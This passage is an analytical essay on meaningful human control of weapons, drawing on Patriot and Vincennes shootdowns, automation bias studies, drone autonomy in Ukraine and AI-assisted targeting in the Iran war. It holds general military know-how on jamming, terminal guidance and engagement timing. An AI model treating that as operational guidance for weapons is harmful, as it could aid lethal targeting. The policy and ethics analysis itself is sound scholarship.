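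Many active protection systems can also shoot down drones or are being adapted to do so, according to TWZ's *Marine Amphibious Combat Vehicles To Get Missile-Swatting Active Protection Systems*. A drone flying at 100 km/h takes 54 seconds to cover 1.5 km. If the sensors detect it at that distance, the crew has time to find out whose it is, so the argument for firing automatically at a rocket doesn't apply.

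A defensive weapon can also help a crew fire back. Trophy calculates where a rocket came from, and the vehicle's other weapons can then aim at that spot. There may be no time to approve stopping the rocket, but the return shot is a separate decision, and it is aimed at people. The crew may want to fire before the attacker reloads, but reloading takes far longer than the rocket's flight. TRADOC estimated that it took about 14 seconds with the RPG-7.

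Like many air defences, the Super aEgis II is defensive and stays in one place, but its targets are people. This South Korean sentry gun can detect them up to 3 km away. Buyers seem to have recognised the difference. The manufacturer originally designed the gun to fire by itself, but prospective customers worried about mistakes and asked for safeguards. By 2017, according to the manufacturer, every user had set it to require a person's approval before firing.

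Sauer (2021) reports in *Stepping back from the brink* that some governments have tried to keep last-ditch defences such as the Phalanx out of the debate about autonomy by calling them "automatic". Bode and Watts (2021) argue in *Meaning-less Human Control* that these weapons belong at the centre of that debate. They studied 28 air defence systems and concluded that automation had gradually moved operators from active control to passive supervision, even in the tightly limited settings that make the weapons seem safe. In CNAS's *Patriot Wars*, a researcher who worked on Patriot for more than 35 years reaches a similar view and describes how hard it can be to prepare operators for their remaining role, and for them to perform it.

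## Is a few seconds in which to stop a weapon enough to control it?

A few seconds is rarely enough to control a weapon, because an operator with so little time can usually do no more than trust the machine. More time does not always help. In 2003 a Patriot crew had about a minute to assess an approaching object and still shot down a friendly aircraft. In 1988 the captain of an American cruiser had several minutes and shot down an airliner.

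### The Tornado

In automatic mode, Patriot fires unless an operator stops it. One of the manufacturer's engineers told John Hawley, the engineering psychologist who wrote *Patriot Wars* for CNAS, that this mode came from Safeguard, a system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where friendly aircraft also fly.

Early on 23 March 2003, a Patriot missile destroyed a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait and killed both crew members. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) reports that the Patriot crew was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado appeared on their screen as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an electronic signal that a friendly aircraft should answer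 automatically, got no reply, and fired.

A minute is several times as long as Kaza and colleagues' volunteers needed to check one object on a radar screen, but this crew had very little information to check the object against. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, so they reached headquarters by radio through a neighbouring battery. They had not loaded the codes for one type of identification signal, and the Tornado's equipment for another had probably lost power without warning its crew. The computer's definition of an anti-radiation missile was broad enough to cover many models from around the world, and the Tornado's descent fitted it. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

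American investigators attributed the misidentification to the Tornado's failed transponder and found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British board agreed that the crew had followed the rules but counted those rules among the causes, along with the crew's training to react quickly and trust the system.

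### The Hornet

After losing the Tornado, commanders tried to add a check. Batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone made a launcher ready.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down an American F/A-18 Hornet over central Iraq and killed its pilot. According to Hawley, radar interference had produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. An officer at the battalion command post ordered the launchers made ready, not intending them to fire, but the batteries were in automatic mode and one fired. The interceptor found the Hornet while searching for the nonexistent missile.

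The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004), which reports the military's official summary, says instead that the command post ordered the launch. Two batteries and the command post had mistaken the jet for a missile, and each one's report made the others more confident. The two accounts differ on whether anyone meant to fire. In either case, agreement between crews with the same equipment and training was weak evidence that the target was a missile, because the same fault could mislead all of them.

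An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer, who could have aborted the missile in flight, but the military punished nobody. Hawley thought the recommendation unfair because the crews had done what the Army trained them to do.

### Why the crews trusted the screen

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, pointed out that coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties during the 30 days of the campaign, while Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles. Patriot shot down two friendly aircraft, or about one per 20,000 sorties. But American Patriot units engaged only 11 targets in total, so 18% of their engagements hit friendly aircraft. If real missiles are rare enough, a system can be wrong about very few aircraft and still be wrong in a large share of its alarms.

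The board concluded that a largely automatic system, with operators trained to trust it, suited heavy missile attacks but was a poor match for this war. It recommended giving operators more control. It also found that the electronic identification system had performed very poorly, as it had in many training exercises.

Hawley's *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007) reports that earlier tests had revealed problems with how Patriot classified objects, but that the Army had not built this knowledge into operators' training. Crews practised fixed drills instead of difficult judgments. The general who asked Hawley to investigate described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". In a briefing described in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army acknowledged that officers had spent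 12 years concentrating on ballistic missiles and had lost some of the skills needed to keep track of aircraft.

### When people make the decision themselves

The *Vincennes* crew made almost the opposite mistake. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas for Dubai. The crew mistook the airliner for an F-14 fighter, and the captain ordered two missiles fired at it, killing all 290 people on board.

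The Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis system had correctly recorded the airliner climbing, while crew members reported that it was descending towards them. The inquiry blamed their error on stress and the expectation of an attack. The captain decided to fire between three and four minutes after he first regarded the aircraft as a possible threat. The *Vincennes* crew would have done better to believe their computer, unlike the Patriot crews, who needed to doubt theirs more.

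Another American cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024. According to Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025), the ship fired at two American Super Hornets within about a minute, believing they were anti-ship missiles. It hit one, whose crew ejected safely, and narrowly missed the other. The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification equipment had been unreliable for weeks, but that the crew on duty did not know it was failing. Some of the crew also believed every friendly aircraft had already landed.

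The inquiry found that the captain's decision to shoot was wrong given all the information available. After someone called over the radio, "Stop shooting at us", the battle watch captain gave no order to hold or cease fire for almost five minutes. If the crew had planned more shots, a veto that took this long would have come too late to stop them.

In March 2026 three American F-15Es went down over Kuwait. CENTCOM's *Three U.S. F-15s Involved in Friendly Fire Incident in Kuwait; Pilots Safe* (2026) attributed the losses to Kuwaiti air defences. Unconfirmed reports cited in Ryan's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Suspected in Downing of Three U.S. F-15Es* suggest that a fighter pilot fired the missiles, which would mean that a human made this decision too.

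These accidents show that a human decision can be as bad as an automatic one. Crews who correctly hold fire rarely make the news, so we can't tell from these accidents whether people or machines make more mistakes.

### Automation bias in experiments

Automation bias leads people to accept a machine's wrong advice, and it can also make them miss problems that the machine does not flag. In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, 1999), students monitored gauges in a simple flight simulation, some with a computer aid that pointed out almost every event they needed to respond to. When the aid missed an event, the students using it responded 59% of the time, while students without an aid responded to the same events 97% of the time.

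In *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, Holbrook and colleagues (2024) studied the effect of bad advice. Volunteers briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then had to remember which was which and decide whether to fire from a simulated drone. A robot gave them advice that was in fact random. When it contradicted their choice, the volunteers usually changed their minds, and their accuracy fell considerably.

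Sharkey cites an experiment by the engineer Mary Cummings that is closer to real military work. Participants supervised Tomahawk missiles in flight while a computer recommended what to do. When the recommendation was wrong, participants who only had to approve it became significantly less accurate.

The volunteers in the first two experiments were not trained crews, and training could reduce the effect. But training can also make the effect worse, as it seems to have done with Patriot before 2003. Hawley writes that the Army has since taught crews how to question the computer's classifications, but that similar mistakes still happen in tests, particularly in situations operators have not practised.

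### Sharkey's five levels

Sharkey uses this research to rank the ways in which people can supervise a weapon.

| Level | What the human does | Sharkey's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | thinks about the target before starting any attack | ideal |
| 2 | chooses from a list of targets that the computer suggests | acceptable if there is time to deliberate |
| 3 | approves a target that the computer has selected | unacceptable |
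| 4 | has a limited time to veto the computer's choice | unacceptable |
| 5 | takes no part in selecting or attacking the target | unacceptable |

The human is in the loop at levels 1 to 3 and on the loop at level 4. Sharkey therefore rejects some systems that cannot attack without human approval.

Sharkey objects to a short veto because people under time pressure fall back on automatic reasoning and accept the explanation that best fits what is in front of them. For example, someone who sees a man firing a rifle may take him for a fighter without looking around enough to see that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. The Patriot crew had a similar problem when they received no reply from the Tornado. This could have meant an enemy missile or a broken transponder, but their screen showed only the first possibility.

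The other objection is that, with a veto, the attack goes ahead unless the operator finds a reason to stop it. Sharkey argues that this undermines the legal presumptions that protect civilians, under which anyone who is unsure should hold fire.

Sharkey gives the Patriot shootdowns as examples of what happens when people have little time to veto an attack. But according to the British inquiry, the crew launched the missile at the Tornado, which sounds more like level 3, where a person approves the computer's choice. The accident is therefore better evidence against hurried approval than against vetoes.

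The five levels also treat every target alike. Amoroso and Tamburrini would instead let the required level depend on the weapon's mission, where it is used and how it works. This is sensible, but a rule that allows automatic fire only at missiles works only if the computer can tell missiles from aircraft, which Patriot failed to do.

### Measuring the operator's share

Even if an operator has a working veto, it may make almost no difference to what the weapon does. Douer and Meyer (2018), in *The Responsibility Quantification (ResQu) Model of Human Interaction with Automation*, propose a way to measure that difference. The human's share is the part of the outcome that one could not have predicted from the machine's information alone:

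*human share = H(outcome, given the machine's information) ÷ H(outcome)*

*H* is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. For two outcomes with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it equals −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*). This is 1 if both are equally likely and 0 if one is certain. If the machine's information is enough to predict every shot, the human's share is 0.

Suppose that half of all approaching objects are hostile and that the machine labels 95% of objects correctly. The operator judges each object from separate information, so the operator's mistakes are independent of the machine's. In the earlier example of gathering evidence, a hurried operator was right 88% of the time, and one who took two and a half times as long was right 98% of the time.

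When the hurried operator and the machine disagree, the machine is right 72% of the time. An operator who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should therefore always defer to the machine. Every shot then follows the machine's label, and the human's share of control is 0, even though the veto works perfectly.

The slower operator is more accurate than the machine and should always go by their own judgment. They still agree about 93% of the time, so the machine's label predicts most of what the operator will do. The remaining uncertainty is *H*(0.068) = 0.36 bits, and the human's share is 36%.

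The hurried operator's veto can still be useful if one kind of mistake is worse than the other. When the machine labels an object hostile and the operator disagrees, there is a 28% chance that the object is harmless. Holding fire is then the better choice if shooting a harmless object is more than 2.6 times as bad as letting a hostile one through, which may well be true if the object could be an airliner. If the weapon fires only when both agree, it shoots at 0.6% of harmless objects instead of 5%, but lets through 16% of hostile ones instead of 5%. Requiring agreement also raises the human's share to 32%.

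The measure is limited as a guide to responsibility because it reflects how much people influence the outcome but not how well they use that influence. An operator who ignored the machine and flipped a coin would have a share of 100%, while the slower operator, who makes every decision carefully, gets only 36%. The measure is also an average over many cases, so it cannot be used to decide who is to blame for a particular shot.

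Douer and Meyer's model leaves out time and assumes we know how accurate the human and the machine are. Time matters in this example only because the hurried operator has gathered less evidence. But the result supports their main point that we can't tell much about how much a human contributes from a rule requiring one in the loop. If all the operator's information comes from the machine, extra time to look at the same screen may add nothing.

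### Have air defences lowered the standard?

Bode and Watts argue that decades of using air defence systems have gradually changed what states regard as enough human control. The move to passive supervision left operators with a role that looks small but is extremely difficult to perform. This became normal through use, without any government announcing that it was acceptable. At least 89 armed forces now have such air defence systems.

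They base this argument on their catalogue of systems and on case studies of failures, including the Patriot accidents, Flight 655 and the airliners shot down over Ukraine in 2014 and Iran in 2020. Case studies of failures are a good way to learn how supervision breaks down, but they cannot show how often this happens. The catalogue describes what systems can do, so it is not evidence of what states believe they ought to do.

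The way people define control gives their argument some direct support. Horowitz and Scharre rejected any definition that would forbid weapons already in uncontroversial use, which lets existing practice set the standard. But practice has also moved towards more control at times. After 2003, the American military added more oversight of Patriot firing decisions, and the Air Force kept the authority to approve Patriot shots.

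The best reply to Bode and Watts is that these defences save lives. The Defense Science Board judged that Patriot had stopped eight of the nine Iraqi missiles it engaged in 2003, and probably the ninth. None of the nine caused damage or deaths. In June 2025, American and Qatari Patriot batteries defeated an Iranian missile attack on Al Udeid air base with no American or Qatari casualties, according to CENTCOM's *U.S. and Qatari Forces Successfully Defend Against Iranian Ballistic Missile Attack* (2025). Israel's Iron Dome has protected towns from thousands of rockets. Even Hawley, who warned about Patriot's automatic mode as early as 1992, thinks that defending against a large missile attack requires a high level of automation, and that operators who trust the system too little can also cause disaster.

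This is a strong argument for automatic fire at ballistic missiles, but it doesn't justify automatic fire at everything else. Nine missiles in 30 days was far from a saturation attack. Hawley's main criticism is that Patriot's automatic mode was nearly all-or-nothing: the crew had few points at which they could influence a decision without taking over the whole process.

### What makes a veto real

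An operator needs enough time to check the target and press the button, and more time if they first have to work out what is happening.

The operator also needs information from a source other than the system they are checking. A flight plan, a call to another unit or a camera image could have raised doubts about how the system identified the Tornado. Bode and Watts add that operators must understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong. Otherwise they may not know which information to look for.

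An operator who doubts the machine may be the most junior person in the room, so crews need the authority to stop a shot without waiting for a superior, and some assurance that they will not be punished for reasonably holding fire. They also need a way to make the order heard. On the *Gettysburg*, people ignored or did not hear calls to cease fire.

Finally, the weapon needs a safe default for when nobody decides in time. For an unidentified aircraft, the safe default will usually be to hold fire. Putting Patriot's launchers on standby was meant to provide such a default, but it failed because the command to prepare a launcher also allowed it to fire. A safer design would require a separate command to fire.

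People may die if a crew holds fire against a ballistic missile. After the Hornet was lost, the Air Force barred Patriot crews from firing at anything without its approval, even in self-defence. This protected friendly aircraft, but a ballistic missile would often have arrived before the crew got permission to fire. Iraq fired no more missiles that Patriot had to stop, so nobody found out how much harm the rule would have done.

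## Do attacking weapons have to decide without a human?

Attacking weapons rarely have to decide without a human, because the attacker can usually wait. If an attack drone holds fire, its target normally survives and the attacker can try again later. Waiting can still lead to deaths, for example when a tank that the drone did not attack goes on to shell a trench.

Armed forces and weapon makers give four reasons for letting an attacking weapon choose its own targets: jamming cuts off the operator, there are too many targets to review, some targets disappear within minutes, and an enemy that automates its decisions will act first. Jamming prevents a human decision even when there is plenty of time, because a pilot can't choose a target without a picture from the drone.

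### When jamming cuts the link

Pilots in Ukraine steer many small attack drones by radio, watching video from the drone's camera. A jammer drowns out the pilot's commands with noise on the same frequency. Radio signals weaken with the square of the distance, so the jammer's advantage grows as the drone gets closer to it:

*jamming ÷ command signal = (jammer's power ÷ pilot's power) × (distance to pilot ÷ distance to jammer)²*

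Suppose a jammer beside the target is as powerful as the pilot's transmitter, which is 10 km from the target. Halfway along the flight, the two signals reach the drone at equal strength. At 500 m from the target, the jamming is about 360 times as strong as the pilot's commands. Radios that change frequency can resist some jamming, but hills and buildings may block the pilot's signal as the drone descends.

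Engineers therefore automate the end of the flight, a technique called terminal guidance. NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026) describes a test of a drone that dozens of military units use, made by the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law. The pilot flew towards a moving car, selected it on a monitor and let go of the control stick once a red flash showed that the drone had locked on. An onboard computer can then steer for the last 500 m, using a neural network trained on hours of combat footage.

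At 100 km/h, those 500 m take 18 seconds. If the link has failed by then, nobody can call off the attack when a bus pulls up beside the target. But a human has chosen that particular target, and artillery crews have long fired shells that nobody can recall and that stay in the air for more than 18 seconds.

A drone that searches for its own target leaves much more to the machine. People choose the area and the kind of object, as they do for the radar-hunting Harpy, and the software chooses which object to hit. Ukraine has used both methods. Its former defence minister said Ukrainian quadcopters had killed Russian soldiers in autonomous mode as early as 2024, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine*. Every Ukrainian drone company interviewed for Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting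 push* (2026) said it left the final decision to an operator. Both statements can be true, since the companies spoke only for their own products.

Descriptions of these drones often don't say which method they use. LB.ua's *Спинити розвиток вже неможливо* (2026), an interview about drone autonomy, describes Bumblebee drones that can recognise a target, lock on and hit it with or without a pilot, even under jamming. This could mean that the drones finish an attack a pilot started or that they start one themselves.

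The difference between the methods can also become unclear in flight. If a locked vehicle passes behind trees, the software has to find it again and may pick up a similar vehicle that no human chose. An expert quoted in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* expects operators to remain necessary because they can guide the drone to the right area before it starts to search. A drone that flew 200 km by itself might stray and endanger civilians or friendly troops. This is a good reason to keep an operator for the journey, but the operator would still not choose the target.

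### The petrol station in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone flew towards a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia, a Ukrainian city less than 20 km from the front. It failed to clear an apartment building, hit a wall and exploded, killing three people. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026), which summarises a New York Times investigation, reports that operators had chosen the station but onboard software was to pick the exact target. Developers had reportedly trained the software to recognise propane tanks.

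The evidence comes mostly from Ukrainian officers and specialists who examined the wreckage. They found no antennas for remote control on such drones, though Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* points out that a drone without antennas could be following a programmed route. The onboard computers are stronger evidence. They were not encrypted, and investigators found that they held terrain images for navigation and code listing the kinds of object the drone should attack. Nvidia confirmed from photographs that it had made the computer modules.

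Neither jamming nor a lack of time explains why the machine had to choose the target. A petrol station does not move. The operators could have marked one tank on an aerial photograph before launch and had the software match the camera's view to it. Choosing a tank on board may have been more convenient, or more robust if the photographs were old, but those are weaker reasons than necessity. (The deaths themselves resulted from a navigation error, which a drone with a human-chosen target could also have made.)

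### Keeping the link, or giving up the attack

Some drones avoid radio jamming by unrolling a thin optical fibre behind them, which carries video to the pilot and commands back to the drone. Light travels 20 km through glass in about 0.1 milliseconds, so the delay is negligible, and the drone emits no radio signal for the enemy to detect. But the spool's weight reduces the explosives the drone can carry, the fibre can snag or break, and many cables reach only 10 to 20 km, which is too short for a target 200 km away.

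Designers can also make the drone abort if it loses its signal before a human has approved a target. If jamming breaks the link on half of all flights, the attacker needs twice as many drones per attack. If it breaks the link on nine flights in ten, the attacker needs ten times as many, and the enemy has a strong reason to buy more jammers. The drone also needs somewhere safe to land or explode, which is hard to find if satellite navigation has failed too.

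| Design | What a human chooses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Fibre-optic control | the target, with a chance to abort until impact | short range, less explosive, broken cables |
| Abort if the signal fails | the target | failed attacks |
| Terminal guidance | the target, before lock-on | nobody may be able to abort the last few seconds |
| Search without a link | the area and type of target | the machine may choose the wrong object |

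For most attacks near the front, terminal guidance removes much of the military argument for letting the drone search for targets. The argument is strongest for long flights against moving targets, because the attacker can't control the drone by cable or mark the target beforehand.

### Too many targets to review

A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate their movements. Suppose 60 drones each find a possible target at the same time. An operator who takes 12 seconds per object, as in Kaza and colleagues' radar task, needs 12 minutes to check them all.

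That may be fine over an undefended depot, where the drones can circle. But if defenders shoot down five drones a minute, the attacker loses half the swarm before it attacks. With four operators, the attacker loses only a fifth, though each operator needs a working video link. The software can meanwhile keep the drones apart and plan their routes without deciding what to attack.

Software can also list targets faster than people can check them. In April 2024, +972 Magazine and the Hebrew news site Local Call reported on Lavender, a program that had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians in Gaza as suspected militants. Their sources were six Israeli intelligence officers, one of whom described spending about 20 seconds on each name before approving an attack, mainly to check that the person was a man. The officers said the army knew the program was wrong in about 10% of cases.

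The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants. It described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence and said its rules required analysts to examine each target independently. The officers were anonymous, so outsiders can't tell how typical the 20 seconds were. But nothing about the targets would have required such a short check. One person spending 20 seconds on each of 37,000 names would need about 206 hours, and thirty people could spend ten minutes on each in the same time.

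### What AI did in the Iran war

American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war against Iran, which began on 28 February 2026, and 13,000 within a month, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). They used the Maven Smart System, Palantir software that combines intelligence from many sources, ranks targets and recommends weapons. Admiral Brad Cooper, the American commander in the region, said that humans kept final authority over what to attack and when.

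On the first day, two Tomahawk missiles hit an elementary school in Minab and killed more than 150 people, most of them children. *Pentagon Investigators Say Overreliance on Palantir AI Tech Contributed to U.S. Strike* (Torpey, 2026) summarises the fullest account, a Bloomberg investigation citing officials involved in a Pentagon review that was still unreleased in late November. American databases listed the site as a military base, although walls had separated the school from the neighbouring base by about 2017. An analyst noticed changes in 2019 but recorded them in a system not connected to the main targeting database.

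The planners assessed and approved more than 1,000 potential targets within days, according to The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, and the officials said this pace left less time for extra checks. The command had also cut its civilian harm prevention team from ten people to one, and nobody from such a team reviewed the site before the missiles were launched.

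Officials disagree about how much the software contributed. In *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026), former military officials said that human analysts had missed the school. Bloomberg's sources later said that some staff had relied too heavily on Maven and expected it to flag outdated records. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that there was no evidence its software was at fault. No published evidence shows that an AI system decided by itself to attack the school.

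The school was far from an emergency target. It had stood there for years, and people normally had 24 to 48 hours before a strike to recheck such a target. Checking 1,000 targets for an hour each would take 42 people three eight-hour days, which the American military could easily manage. Planners may have had good reason to strike launchers and air defences all at once, before the enemy could hide them, but a strike on a building can be postponed.

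More time alone would not have been enough. The target passed review by intelligence staff, imagery specialists, lawyers and commanders, who apparently all trusted the same outdated classification. Searching Google Maps, which showed the school, would have helped more than spending another hour on the same file. AI could also help. After the strike, Palantir added features that look for reasons to disqualify a target, and these have reportedly already caught some anomalies.

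Without careful human checks, large numbers of targets can also mean large numbers of mistakes. Military Times cites 2024 Pentagon figures in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. In bad conditions, Maven's accuracy fell below 30%. Newer software is probably better, but if the 60% figure still held, 1,000 machine identifications would include about 400 errors, and people would need time to find them.

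### Targets that disappear

Mobile missile launchers are a much better argument for speed than anything in the Minab case. A truck carrying a missile may leave its hiding place, fire and drive away within minutes. If a commander waits for a lawyer's advice, the truck may be gone, and the next missile could hit a city.

The time left for a decision depends mostly on how far the weapon is from its target. Suppose a launcher stays in the open for ten minutes after a sensor detects it, and the attacker's missile flies at 250 m/s.

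| Distance to the launcher | Flight time | Time left to decide |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km | 20 s | 9 min 40 s |
| 50 km | 3 min 20 s | 6 min 40 s |
| 150 km | 10 min | none |

A weapon fired from 150 km away would reach the launcher too late even if the decision to fire were instant. A crew 5 km away has time to verify the target, look for civilians and ask a commander. Moving weapons closer can therefore save more time than removing the human from the decision, though it also exposes the weapons to enemy fire.

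Ordinary targeting procedures can still be far too slow. The head of The Fourth Law told NPR that machines decide in microseconds, whereas human control takes minutes, hours and sometimes days. Much of that delay is waiting for permission, which commanders can give beforehand. With lawyers' advice, they can approve attacks on a certain type of launcher in a certain area, and leave the crew to confirm that the object is a launcher and that no civilians are nearby. If the crew takes 30 seconds to do this, it has more than six minutes to spare in the case shown in the table's second row.

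In the 1991 Gulf War, the main difficulty in attacking Iraq's mobile Scud launchers was finding them. According to the US Air Force's *Gulf War Air Power Survey* (1993), American aircrews saw 42 Scud launches but located the launcher well enough to drop weapons only eight times. The survey could not confirm that aircraft had destroyed a single mobile launcher. Faster approval would hardly have helped the crews the other 34 times, because they had nothing to aim at. Sensors are much better today, but decoys and camouflage still work. The head of another Ukrainian drone company told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets because the rest are camouflaged.

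The hardest case combines a fleeting target with a lost link. A drone far behind enemy lines, with its radio jammed, may find a launcher that will leave in five minutes. The drone must either decide to attack without a human or let the launcher escape. But commanders knew before the drone took off that it might lose its link, so they had already decided how to weigh missing a launcher against bombing a fuel truck by mistake.

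### An enemy that decides faster

From the 1970s, the American fighter pilot John Boyd described combat as a cycle, known as the OODA loop, in which each side observes the situation, orients itself by working out what the observations mean, decides what to do and acts. A side that completes the cycle faster can change the situation before its opponent has finished responding to it. The opponent then makes decisions that no longer fit the situation and falls further behind with each cycle.

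Some strategists expect AI to speed up the cycle until people can't take part. The retired American general John Allen and the entrepreneur Amir Husain called this "hyperwar" in 2017, and Chinese military writers have discussed a battlefield "singularity" after which humans can't keep up. The revised American targeting doctrine of April 2026 draws a similar conclusion about future warfare. NPR reports that Ukraine's president has warned that AI could lead battlefield decisions as soon as 2027.

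How much removing a human check speeds up an attack depends on how long the rest of the attack takes. Sauer divides an attack into finding, fixing, tracking, selecting and engaging the target, and then assessing the result. If these steps take ten minutes, plus 12 seconds for a human check, removing the check makes the attack 2% faster. If they take five seconds, removing the same check makes it more than three times as fast. Forecasts of machine-speed war are therefore more plausible for close fights between machines than for attacks in which a drone spends half an hour flying to the target.

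Some evidence suggests that machines win close-range fights against humans. In 2020, in a contest run by the Pentagon's research agency DARPA, a computer program beat an experienced F-16 pilot 5–0 in simulated dogfights. But the program received its opponent's exact position from the simulator, so the contest tested fast, precise flying but not the ability to find an enemy.

Sensors sometimes miss the enemy completely. On 1 March 2026, an Iranian drone killed six American soldiers at Port Shuaiba in Kuwait. CBS News' *Army investigation defends handling of deadly Iranian drone strike* reports that the drone went undetected, so faster decisions could not have stopped it. Survivors also complained that the post was not fortified against drones. Fortifications can protect people without anyone having to make a decision during the attack.

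The Iran war is a larger but less direct test. In March, Cooper said that AI let American leaders make decisions faster than the enemy could react. By July the command had mostly run out of designated targets, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces in the region. Steven Feldstein, a former American official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. This is convincing as a criticism of strategy, but it doesn't show that speed is useless in a single engagement, because an army can win nearly every fight and still fail to get what it wanted from the war. A proper test of the claim would compare similar engagements, with the same sensors and weapons, in which only the decision time differed, and the accounts of the Iran war don't do that.

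Acting quickly on wrong information can also be worse than acting slowly. In the spring of 2026, American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because of a false intelligence report, written with the help of a chatbot, that it was carrying nuclear weapons material. They discovered the mistake when aircraft were already in the air, according to The New Republic's *U.S. Nearly Started Another War After Military Used AI to Write Report*. If the aircraft had arrived sooner, the forces might have discovered the mistake too late. Boyd considered orientation the most important part of the cycle, and automating the decision does not correct a bad orientation.

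### When an attacker cannot wait

An attacker usually chooses when and where to strike, how many weapons to use and how long to study the target, whereas a defender has to respond whenever a missile appears. This is the main reason a lack of time can justify letting a warship's defences fire automatically but seldom justifies the same for an attack drone. But the distinction depends more on the situation than on the type of weapon. Troops who launch a drone at an approaching tank did not choose the moment, and neither did a crew that finds a launcher about to fire.

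Drones that intercept other drones are the clearest exception. The interceptor attacks, but in response to something already on its way to a city. If an attack drone flies at 50 m/s and an interceptor meets it head-on at 80 m/s, they cover the last 500 m between them in less than four seconds. A small steering error then means a miss, so there is a strong case for letting a computer steer. The Fourth Law's software already recognises flying objects as well as vehicles.

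Even so, a human may have time to choose the target. If radar detects the attack drone 30 km away, the defenders have ten minutes before it arrives, and an operator can use some of that time to identify it before launching the interceptor. In a raid by hundreds of drones, operators may have only seconds for each, as a ship's crew does in a saturation attack. Automatic target selection is easier to justify in such a raid than against vehicles on a road, because the attacking drones have nobody on board. The remaining danger is that the interceptor will mistake a friendly drone or a small piloted aircraft for an attacker.

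## Can limits set in advance count as meaningful human control?

Limits set in advance can count as meaningful human control if the machine has a narrow job and works in a small area for a short time, and if its users know what it will do there. A gun that fires only at fast objects heading for its ship can meet that standard on the open sea. A drone that searches for targets for hours usually cannot, because the situation may have changed since someone launched it.

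### Tracking and tracing

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) bases its defence of prior control on the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of moral responsibility. In this theory, people are responsible for an action if the process that led to it could respond to reasons and was their own. Someone with a severe phobia of open spaces fails the first condition if they see a good reason to go out and help a stranger but are unable to do it. A victim of brainwashing fails the second because the reasons they respond to are somebody else's. The paper treats a machine as part of the process by which people act, and adapts both conditions to it.

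Tracking means that the system responds to the relevant human reasons and to the facts that bear on them. Suppose a commander would not attack a building with children inside. The system tracks that reason only if it would hold fire whenever children were there. Good test results do not prove that it would. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs by looking for snow in the background. It did well on its test pictures but would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

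The relevant reasons need not be those of the person using the machine. A self-driving car should follow the traffic rules even if its driver interprets them differently. Planners can also improve tracking by changing the surroundings. A car that handles cyclists badly may track the relevant reasons well enough on a road with a separate cycle lane.

Tracing means that at least one person who designs or uses the system understands what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects. The model is the drunk driver, who may be unable to control the car when it crashes but chose to drink knowing that they would drive. Pilots are in a similar position when they let a collision-avoidance system steer in a split-second emergency. A pilot who never checked whether the system would let them do their duty may be responsible for a collision they could no longer prevent. If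 the pilot did check and a mechanic or designer made the mistake, responsibility traces back to that person instead.

Neither condition requires anyone to act at the last moment, so people can in principle control a machine faster than they are. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven still thought that the weapons of 2018 could not track the judgments that the law of war requires on an ordinary battlefield. They also accept that people can control a machine and use it badly. For example, a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack is both in control of the weapon and guilty.

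### Orders for a machine that nobody can reach

*Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders deliberate beforehand and write an "advance control directive", modelled on the advance care directives in which patients state what treatment they want if they become unable to decide. Before writing it, commanders would rehearse the mission in simulation with lawyers, engineers and other experts. The simulation would slow down a fast system, such as a defence against cyberattacks, so that commanders could follow each decision, and speed up a slow one, such as an undersea patrol, to keep their attention.

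The directive would describe the machine, the conditions it can work in, the missions it may carry out and the risks the commander accepts. It would also specify which behaviour the manufacturer is responsible for and which the commander is. Devitt also wants commanders to consider inaction, for example whether an uncrewed vessel should reveal its position to help a stranded boat.

Devitt admits that the medical model has a poor record. Care directives have helped some patients, including people with dementia, but much of the evidence suggests that they do not improve the outcomes that matter. Illness changes quickly, and people find it hard to foresee the choices they will face. Devitt thinks a machine may be easier to plan for, because designers can limit what it does and its goals will not change.

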